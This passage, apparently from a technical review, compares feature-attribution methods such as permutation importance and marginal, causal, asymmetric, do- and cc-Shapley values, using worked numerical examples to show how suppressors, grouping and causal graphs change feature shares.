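| Permutation importance, and removal by setting a weight to zero | FIRM, the standard deviation of that average |
| Partial dependence and counterfactual explanations | Shapley values of explained variance, calculated from one full model |
| Shapley values of explained variance, with a new model for each coalition | |

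The first three methods in the right-hand column measure how each feature, taken alone, varies with the output. Conditional Shapley values also use the relationships in the data, but their calculation includes the contribution of x2 with x1 held fixed, and x1 is a collider. Refitting the model for each coalition has the same weakness. In the diabetes example, it gives carbohydrates half of the rise from 50% to 67%, or about 12% of the explained variance.

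Common tests of faithfulness also use permutation and removal, two of the methods in the left-hand column. An attribution that credits a suppressor will tend to pass those tests because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

The results cover only a linear problem with two features and a suppressor that is unrelated to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues say it is unclear what the correct importance would be if the suppressor carried a little of the signal. The methods that did well here can also fail elsewhere. If two features are each +1 or −1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither feature alone is associated with the outcome. A method that scores features one at a time would therefore give both of them zero, even though together they determine the outcome.

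### The case for formal definitions

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that such results point to a wider problem. Developers usually design an algorithm first and let its output define "importance", so nobody can tell whether the output is correct. They propose starting with what users need to know, turning that into a formal problem, and only then designing a method and testing it against known answers.

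Their one formal requirement, the statistical association property, is that a feature should get credit only when it is associated with the outcome. The linear benchmark described earlier is based on this rule. They consider the property necessary, but not sufficient, for finding faults in data, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change. Glucose, for example, is strongly associated with diabetes but doesn't cause it.

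It is less clear that the property is necessary. In the random-signs example, both features could be real causes of the outcome, but a method with the property would have to give each a share of zero. Scoring the two features as one group avoids this, because the pair is associated with the outcome. The requirement is therefore more useful as a warning about particular features than as a rule for every method.

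Haufe and colleagues also point out that an auditor checking a hiring model for discrimination can't tell from a protected attribute's share alone why the model puts weight on it. The attribute may predict job performance, or it may help remove irrelevant differences from another feature. In the second case, the weight can make the predictions less dependent on the attribute. In the earlier model x1 − x2, for example, the predictions are unrelated to x2 although x2 has a weight of −1.

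### When credit for a suppressor is correct

The diet share is still correct about the model. The model subtracts 0.0067 per gram, so entering a different breakfast changes its output. Someone deciding whether to keep asking patients about breakfast should know that the question raises the explained variance from 50% to 67%. Haufe and colleagues themselves give the example of a developer who wants to remove unused features and so needs to know every feature the model uses.

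Dillon and colleagues make the same point about the subscription model. A finance team can use the link between bug reports and renewal to forecast revenue, as long as customers keep behaving as before. The link becomes misleading when another team uses the model to decide how to keep more customers, because the company then changes the behaviour that the model learned from.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "important" means. It would be accurate to label carbohydrates "used by the model" but false to label them a "risk factor."

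### What grouping changes

Grouping can remove some of these errors. If glucose and carbohydrates form one "blood test" group, its contribution is 0.67 − 0.34, which comes to 0.34 when calculated from the unrounded values, or 100% of the difference from the average. This equals the contribution of the corrected reading, and breakfast no longer appears protective. In the subscription example, a group containing usage, upgrades and advertising would include both the real causes and their stand-in, so it would matter less which of them the model used.

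Grouping also helps when features are steps on the same causal path. If education and income form one group, the group's contribution is 3, which is the true effect of setting both to 1. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* proposes using medical knowledge to group the features of clinical models, as a step towards explanations with a causal meaning.

But a correct group total doesn't show which feature to change. Spending more on advertising would still do nothing, however large its group's share. Similarly, the "blood test" group is still not a cause of diabetes, because glucose is an effect of the disease.

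The most misleading groups mix causes with effects. Suppose a cause x raises an outcome y one for one, and a later measurement e records y with some error:

y = x + noise

e = y + noise

If x and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, the best predictor of y is ½x + ½e. When x and e both equal 2, each contributes 1 point, so a group containing both gets 2 points. Raising x by 1 raises y by 1, twice what its weight suggests, while changing e has no effect on y. The group total doesn't show that, of the two, only x affects y.

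Groups named after a data source often have this problem. A "medical history" group may contain both an old injury that caused a patient's pain and the painkillers a doctor prescribed for it. An analyst who plans to make causal claims should therefore sort the features by when they occurred and what they affect before sorting them by source.

### When a partial dependence curve has a causal reading

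A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average output changes as the analyst sets a feature or group to different values and leaves the other features as they are in the data. Each point on the curve is the marginal value function for that group alone. Zhao and Hastie noticed that its formula matches one that Judea Pearl derived for estimating causal effects, called back-door adjustment. If S is the group and C contains the other features, Pearl's formula is

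E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = average over X_C of E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C]

The left side is the average real outcome if someone sets the group to x_S. A good predictive model can estimate the inner expectation on the right side, and averaging that estimate over the data gives the partial dependence curve.

The formula is valid if C meets the back-door criterion, which has two parts.

- C contains nothing that the group affects.
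- C blocks every back-door path, which is a path between the group and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the group.

A feature in C blocks a path if it is a middle step or a common cause on that path. A collider blocks a path only when neither it nor anything it affects is in C.

For carbohydrates in the diabetes model, C contains glucose, which carbohydrates affect, so the criterion fails. The curve falls by 0.0067 per gram, although the true effect is zero. Without glucose in the model, the curve would correctly be flat. For glucose, no choice of C would meet the criterion, because the arrow from diabetes to glucose is a back-door path with no variable in between that C could include to block it.

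Zhao and Hastie applied the criterion to air pollution and house prices in the Boston data. They judged that pollution was unlikely to affect the other features, and assumed that those features blocked every back-door path. The curves were nearly flat up to a nitric oxide level of about 0.67, where prices dropped. They left open whether pollution caused the drop or some confounding remained. They argued that such curves can suggest causal hypotheses but can't replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

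### Why a Shapley share needs more

To interpret a partial dependence curve causally, the analyst needs a causal reading for one group. A Shapley share combines the values of every coalition, so the analyst needs a causal reading for each coalition. With groups A and B, for example, A's share depends on v(A), v(B) and v(A and B).

The back-door criterion can hold for every coalition only if no group of features affects any other. If group A affects group B, the features outside coalition A include some that A affects, so the criterion fails. Income data, medical history and behaviour will seldom meet this condition.

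In the savings example, the income curve can be read causally because education is the only other feature and income doesn't affect it, but the education curve can't be read this way. The table compares the marginal coalition values with the average savings that would result from actually setting the features to 1.

| Features set to 1 | Marginal v(S) | Average savings after a real intervention |
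|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| education | 1 | 3 |
| income | 2 | 2 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

The Shapley formula gives education 1 point and income 2 points when applied to the marginal values, but gives education 2 points and income 1 point when applied to the interventions. Income's share falls from 67% to 33%, even though income's own curve was correct. Both totals are 3 points, so checking the sum would not reveal the difference.

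### Comparison with a randomized experiment

A randomized experiment on a group of features does not require most of these conditions. If researchers assign the group's values at random, neither a confounder nor the outcome can influence them. The researchers can then compare average outcomes directly, without a predictive model. They still have to define the intervention precisely, and the result applies only to that intervention and to people like those in the experiment.

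Suppose researchers randomly assign people to eat 60 or 110 grams of carbohydrate before the blood test. About 15% of each arm would have diabetes. With 1,000 people per arm, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 3 percentage points, which rules out the 34-point fall that the diet contribution seems to imply. The model's average prediction would also be the same in both arms, because the larger breakfast raises glucose by 20 units and the diet and glucose contributions cancel.

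An experiment with two arms gives the total effect of one group, but dividing an effect among groups takes more arms. With two groups, researchers would need four arms, in which they change neither group, only the first, only the second, or both. The average outcomes in these arms are the coalition values, and the Shapley formula turns them into shares of a real effect. Five groups would need 32 arms, and few experiments could include that many.

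*Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) avoids this problem by using a statistical model of how patients in a two-arm trial move from one medical event to the next. It sorts the possible transitions into groups. For each coalition of groups, it calculates the probability of the outcome if the transitions in the coalition happened at the rates seen in treated patients and the rest at the rates seen in the control arm. The Shapley values add up to the total effect of the treatment on patients, so each is a share of that effect rather than of a prediction.

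For LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, seven groups of transitions required 128 such calculations. Only the two that use rates from a single arm correspond to treatments that patients received. The other 126 depend on the assumption that rates from the two arms can be combined, which randomizing the drug doesn't guarantee.

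## Attribution methods that use a causal graph

If an analyst knows which real features cause which others, a calculation can replace experiments on every combination of groups. Five methods build this knowledge into the Shapley calculation.

| Method | What it explains | Causal knowledge it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | The model's output | An order that puts causes before their effects | What does each feature add to the prediction once its causes are known? |
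| Causal Shapley values | The model's output | The same kind of order, plus the reason why features tied in that order are associated | How would the output change if someone set the real features? |
| do-Shapley values | The outcome | A causal graph, including any hidden common causes | How would the average outcome change if someone set the real features? |
| cc-Shapley values | The outcome | A causal graph without hidden common causes | What does a feature reveal about the outcome when someone sets the other features? |
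| Intrinsic causal contributions | The outcome | A causal graph and an equation for every variable | How much of the outcome's variation starts at each variable? |

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal Shapley value" as another name for the do-Shapley value. A reader can tell the two apart by checking whether the value function contains the model's output f(X) or the real outcome Y.

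### Explaining the model's output

*Causal Shapley Values* applies the usual Shapley formula to the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The argument for marginal values used the same expression, but there the intervention changed only the numbers passed to the model. Here the intervention changes the real features, so any other features they affect also change.

In the earlier example, the model is f = x1, the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.8, and both features equal 2. The graph affects only the value of the coalition that contains x2 alone. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 2 raises the average of x1 to 1.6. The conditional value function gives the same value, so group 1 again gets 1.2 points and group 2 gets 0.8.

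If x1 causes x2 instead, setting x2 has no effect on x1, so the average of x1 stays at 0. The same holds if a hidden common cause links the two features. In both cases, group 1 gets 2 points and group 2 gets 0.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, use the causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional value function but average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects:

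φ(i) = average over allowed orders of [ v(i and all features before it) − v(all features before it) ]

If one feature causes the other, only one order is allowed, and the features get the amounts calculated earlier for that order. When neither feature causes the other, or each affects the other, both orders are allowed and the result is the ordinary conditional Shapley value.

| How the features are related | Causal Shapley values (groups 1 and 2) | Asymmetric Shapley values (groups 1 and 2) |
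|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| x1 causes x2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | 2 and 0 | 1.2 and 0.8 |
| Each affects the other | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 |

The data and the model are the same in every row, but group 2's share can be 0%, 40% or 80%. With a hidden common cause, the asymmetric values give group 2 a share of 40% even though changing x2 would not change the output. This is a weakness of the method, because an order alone can't distinguish a common cause from features that affect each other.

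In the earlier savings example, education raised savings both directly and through income, and both features equalled 1. The contributions calculated there from real interventions, 2 points for education and 1 for income, are the causal Shapley values. Asymmetric values give education all 3 points, because this person's income is exactly what one would expect given their education. The causal Shapley value can also be split into direct and indirect parts, so education's 2 points consist of 1 for its direct effect on the output and 1 for its effect through income.

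*Causal Shapley Values* leaves open which way of dividing credit along a causal chain is better. People tend to credit the root cause when events follow a clear order in time, which favours the asymmetric values. But those values can change sharply when the analyst adds an arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent yes-or-no features differ and 0 when they match, and each feature equals 1 half of the time. When the output is 1, both methods give each feature a contribution of ¼. If the analyst adds such an arrow from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric contributions become 0 and ½, while the causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each.

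### What the analyst has to specify

A complete causal graph is rarely available, so *Causal Shapley Values* works with a partial order. The analyst sorts the features into sets, such as date, season and weather, and puts the sets in causal order. For each set with several features, the analyst decides whether those features are associated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another.

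The program then estimates v(S) by drawing the absent features one set at a time, in causal order. Each draw depends on the values in earlier sets. It also depends on the present features in the same set if the features in that set affect one another, but not if they share a hidden common cause.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values are special cases of this procedure. It gives the marginal values if all the features form one set with a hidden common cause, and the conditional values if they form one set and affect one another. Someone who reads ordinary Shapley values as the effects of changing real features is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, one of these two causal structures.

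The paper illustrates the difference with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. A boosted-tree model predicted daily rentals from seven features covering the long-term trend, the season and the weather. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values put almost all the weight on temperature for both days, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric values put most of the weight on season. The causal Shapley values put weight on both season and temperature, and gave different explanations for the two days. These explanations are plausible, but the example has no correct answer to compare them with.

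Causal Shapley values still explain a model, which may use features unrelated to the outcome. These values can therefore credit a suppressor variable even when the graph is correct.

### do-Shapley values

Do-Shapley values, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the model's output with the real outcome:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

In the earlier example, the cause x and the later measurement e both equal 2, and each contributes 1 point to the prediction of y. Their do-Shapley values are 2 for x and 0 for e. A feature that doesn't affect the outcome always gets a do-Shapley value of zero, however useful it is for prediction.

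These values divide the change in the average outcome, which can differ from what happened to one person. If y was actually 2.5, half a point remains unexplained. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) proves that this remainder is the contribution of the outcome's own noise if the noise is added to the effect of the direct causes and the outcome shares no hidden cause with the other variables. The paper also uses the method to explain models by treating a model's output as a variable in the graph, with the model's inputs as its direct causes. The results are then causal Shapley values.

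Estimating v(S) for every coalition is difficult in practice. The traditional approach derives a separate formula for each coalition, such as a back-door adjustment, and fits predictive models for its terms. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. To estimate v(S), they fix the variables in S, run the other equations many times in causal order, and average the outcome. This method is "estimand-agnostic", meaning that the procedure is the same for every coalition.

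They tested the approach on artificial data with known do-Shapley values, using 1,000 cases in each of 30 repetitions. They compared four kinds of structural causal model. Every model had the correct graph, so the test measured only the error from estimating the equations. Models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a linear model did poorly. Marginal Shapley values differed substantially from the correct values. The conclusions were the same when one common cause was hidden.

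### Computing do-Shapley values exactly

A causal graph often makes some coalitions redundant. In the chain X1 → X2 → Y, setting both features has the same effect on Y as setting X2 alone, because X2, once set, no longer responds to X1. Parafita and colleagues use this to avoid repeated calculations. In random graphs with up to 20 variables, the fraction of coalitions they had to evaluate approached the probability of an arrow between two variables. When that probability was 10%, they could skip about 90% of the coalitions.

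The gain was smaller in a test with 100 variables that used 1,000 random orders to explain one case. The calculation took 26 minutes without storing results, 25 minutes with ordinary storage and 21 minutes with the new method. The new method gives no gain when every variable is a direct cause of the outcome, as happens when every variable in the graph is an input to the model being explained.

Witter and colleagues use the same redundancy to compute Shapley values exactly. They sort the coalitions into classes whose members all have the same value, evaluate one coalition from each class, and multiply each result by the total Shapley weight of its class. For d features, there are between about d and 2^d classes, depending on the graph. In 156 real data sets, the number of classes was often well below 2^d.

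When there are too many classes to evaluate them all, the method samples new classes instead of drawing coalitions at random. This was more accurate than Leverage SHAP and RegressionMSR with the same number of evaluations. Once the budget covered every class, the error fell to machine precision, while the standard estimators still had errors with twice that budget.

These experiments test the computation but not the causal claims, because the data sets had no known graphs. Witter and colleagues learned a graph from each data set and treated it as correct.

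### Identifiability

Even a correct graph and unlimited data may not determine a causal effect. An effect is identifiable if every causal model that fits the graph and the observed data implies the same value for it.

Witter and colleagues give an example of an effect that isn't identifiable. Suppose a hidden variable U affects both X and Y, and X may also affect Y. In one possible model, X = U and Y = X − U + noise. In another, X = U and Y = noise. U and the noise are standard normal in both. Because X equals U, X − U cancels in the first model, and both models produce the same data, with X and Y unrelated. But if someone sets X to 2, the average of Y rises to 2 in the first model and stays at 0 in the second. The do-Shapley value of X is therefore either 2 or 0, and we can't tell which from the data.

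Do-Shapley values for d features use the effects of up to 2^d coalitions. Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable, so is the effect of every coalition. With 20 features, an analyst therefore needs to check identifiability only 20 times instead of about a million, and can do so before training anything.

The check is done on an assumed graph, so passing it doesn't show that the graph is right. If the check fails, the analyst can sometimes continue by adding an assumption about the form of the equations, or by using an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the feature of interest.

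### cc-Shapley values

Do-Shapley values are of little use when the features are effects of the outcome, as symptoms and test results often are, because every such feature gets zero. Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", for these cases. The formula is

φ(i) = Σ_S w(S) × ( E[Y | X_i = x_i, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] )

where w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. The analyst observes the feature of interest but sets the other features by intervention. Setting a collider, unlike observing it, doesn't create an association between its causes.

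In the earlier suppressor example, x1 was the outcome y plus a disturbance d, x2 was d alone, and the case to explain had x1 = 3 and x2 = 2. Suppose y and d are independent and standard normal. The best estimate of y from observing x1 alone is 1.5, because y and d contribute equally to the variance of x1. When someone has set x2 to 2, observing x1 gives an estimate of 3 − 2 = 1. The cc-Shapley value of x1 is therefore ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1 = 1.25. The value of x2 is 0, because observing x2 gives no information about y, either alone or when someone has set x1.

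| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley values | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do-Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley values | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The prediction is 1 point above average, but the cc-Shapley values add up to 1.25. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values generally lack the efficiency property, because the formula treats the feature of interest differently from the others. An analyst shouldn't convert the values to percentages, because they aren't shares of a total.

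The asymmetric values also give the suppressor no credit here. Martin and Haufe found the same in their diabetes example, but they object that asymmetric values treat some chains inconsistently. In the chain X → M → Y, X comes first and gets credit for its association with Y. In the reverse chain, Y → M → X, M comes before X. X adds nothing once M is known, so it gets zero. With cc-Shapley values, X gets credit in both chains because the formula always includes a term for X alone.

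That term is also a weakness because it is an ordinary association. A feature can get credit when it merely shares a cause with the outcome or is an effect of it. A high cc-Shapley value is therefore no reason to expect that changing the feature would improve the outcome.

### Evidence for cc-Shapley values

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and an outcome. They measured how one feature's importance changed when they took a second feature into account. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance considerably, while setting it by intervention left that importance the same. This confirms that the method removes collider bias in linear models.

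In the diabetes simulation where ordinary Shapley values made high body mass index look protective, its cc-Shapley values correctly associated it with higher risk.

The real data recorded the levels of eight proteins in cells, each as low, medium or high. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the others, using a causal graph that Martin and Haufe took as known. Ordinary Shapley values were often negative for high levels of the protein P38, and mixed or negative for high levels of PKC. Taken alone, PKC had a slight positive association with PKA, which the cc-Shapley values preserved. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the correct importance of each protein, and agreement with the single-feature associations doesn't establish it.

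The method is also slow. It compares two predictions for each combination of a feature and a set of other features, and eight features have 1,024 such combinations.

### Intrinsic causal contributions

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, divide the outcome's variation according to where it starts. In their example, train A's delay holds up train B, which then holds up train C. Train B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the delay that B adds to what it inherited from A.

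To calculate the contributions, the analyst substitutes the causal equations into one another until the outcome depends only on the noise terms N. The value of a set of noise terms is the amount by which knowing them reduces the outcome's variance, on average:

v(S) = Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | N_S)]

The Shapley formula then divides the whole variance among the variables and the outcome's own noise. No contribution can be negative, so each share lies between 0 and 100%. Janzing and colleagues also offer a version that uses entropy instead of variance. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that works for categories.

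Consider the chain X1 → X2 → Y with independent noise of variance 1 at each variable:

X1 = N1

X2 = X1 + N2

Y = X2 + N3 = N1 + N2 + N3

The variance of Y is 3. Knowing any one of the noise terms reduces it by 1, regardless of which others are already known, so each variable contributes one third of the variance.

Shares of predictive accuracy are quite different. X1 alone explains 1 unit of the variance of Y, X2 alone explains 2, and both together explain 2. The Shapley formula gives X1 0.5 units and X2 1.5 units, or 25% and 75% of the explained variance.

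If the noise is normal, exactly the same data could come from the reverse chain, Y → X2 → X1. The prediction shares would still be 25% and 75%, although neither feature would affect Y and both intrinsic contributions would be zero. The prediction shares can't have a causal meaning, because they stay the same when every arrow is reversed.

An experiment could also measure the one-third share. After X1 has taken its natural value, the experimenter sets X2 to X1 plus a fresh random draw from the distribution of N2. Janzing and colleagues call this a structure-preserving intervention, because it leaves the relationships among all the variables unchanged. The experimenter chose the draw at random, so any association between it and Y must be an effect of X2. The draw accounts for one third of the variance of Y.

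The main weakness is that the result depends on details that the analyst may not know. If the graph leaves out X1, X1's noise becomes part of X2's noise, and X2's share rises from one third to two thirds. Even the graph and the data together may not determine the result. Suppose a computer encrypts a random binary message by flipping each bit whenever the matching bit of a random key is 1. The encrypted text is statistically unrelated to the message, so the data are the same as if the computer had ignored the message and printed the key. By the entropy measure, the message contributes half of each encrypted bit if the computer encrypts it, and nothing if the computer prints the key.

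Janzing and colleagues describe their work as purely theoretical and report no experiments. The contributions they define describe variation across a population and don't explain an individual case.

### Causal order among groups

All five methods can treat groups as units. In the methods that set features, intervening on a group sets all its features at once. The intrinsic contribution method includes all of a group's noise terms together, so in the last example a group containing X1 and X2 accounts for two thirds of the variance.

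The difficulty is putting the groups in causal order. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, Olsen's guide to the shapr package, explains that to compute asymmetric values for groups, users must give the order of the groups instead of the features. For causal Shapley values, users also state which sets of groups tied in this order have a hidden common cause. If users give no causal order, shapr computes ordinary conditional Shapley values by default.

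Some groupings have no causal order. If education affects income and income affects savings, a group containing education and savings is both a cause and an effect of income. The analyst has to split that group or merge it with income.

An order also reduces the computation needed for asymmetric values. The bicycle example has seven features in sets of one, two and four, so only 20 of the 128 coalitions are consistent with the order.

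Merging groups can make the shares less dependent on the graph. In the model f = x1, a group containing both features gets 2 points under every graph in the earlier table. Merging can also solve an identifiability problem. Suppose a hidden common cause links education and income, and education affects savings only through income. The effect of education on savings is then not identifiable. But setting education and income together has the same effect on savings as setting income alone, and that effect can be estimated from the data. A grouping can be usable even if some of its features fail the identifiability check on their own.

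### Learning the graph from data

An analyst without a causal graph may try to learn one. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables appear unrelated in a statistical test that holds certain other variables fixed. It then works out the direction of some of the remaining links, starting with those that point into colliders.

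The data often leave other directions open, so a second algorithm estimates the effects under each graph that remains possible. The method averages these effects for each arrow and combines them into a total effect W(i) of each feature on the outcome. The final contribution is

φ(i) = c × |W(i)| / Σ_j |W(j)| × (causal Shapley value of i)

The constant c makes the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

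Weighting counts the causal effect twice, because the causal Shapley value already includes it. In the savings example, the total effects are 3 for education and 2 for income, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the causal Shapley values of 2 and 1 gives 1.2 and 0.4, which become 2.25 and 0.75 after rescaling. Education's share rises from 67% to 75%, even though the graph and the effects have not changed.

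The rescaling can also hide mistakes in the graph. Ng and colleagues prove that a feature gets zero if the learned graph has no path from it to the outcome. This property is desirable, as they say, when the graph is correct, but a test can miss a weak relationship, especially in a small sample. If the algorithm wrongly removed the arrow from income to savings, income would get 0 points and education would get all 3. The total would still be right, and readers couldn't tell from the table that the model relies on income.

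### What a wrong graph does

More data can't always correct a wrong graph. If x1 and x2 are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the data look the same whether x1 causes x2, x2 causes x1 or a hidden common cause affects both. No algorithm can determine which graph is correct from the data alone, even though the three graphs give group 2 very different shares.

Under stronger assumptions, an algorithm can infer the causal direction. In their linear simulations, Martin and Haufe learned the graphs with an algorithm that assumes linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise. The simulated data met both assumptions, but an analyst with real data would have to justify them.

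Reversing an arrow in the causal graph can greatly change the shares. Suppose the analyst of the savings data believes that income causes education. If the variance of education equals that of the noise in income, someone with 1 extra unit of income has half a unit of extra education on average. The table shows the causal Shapley values under both graphs.

| Features set to 1 | Average savings if education causes income | Average savings if income causes education |
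|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| education | 3 | 1 |
| income | 2 | 2.5 |
| both | 3 | 3 |
| Contribution of education | 2 (67%) | 0.75 (25%) |
| Contribution of income | 1 (33%) | 2.25 (75%) |

The predictions and the data are the same in both columns, so testing accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to a wrong graph. It also lacks the protection of some traditional estimators, which remain correct if one of their two fitted models is wrong.

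An analyst can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong graph by asking subject experts which graphs are plausible, computing the shares under each and reporting the range. If experts can't settle whether education causes income or the reverse, the analyst should report that education's share is 67% or 25%, depending on the causal direction. Averaging the two would give 46%, which is correct under neither graph.
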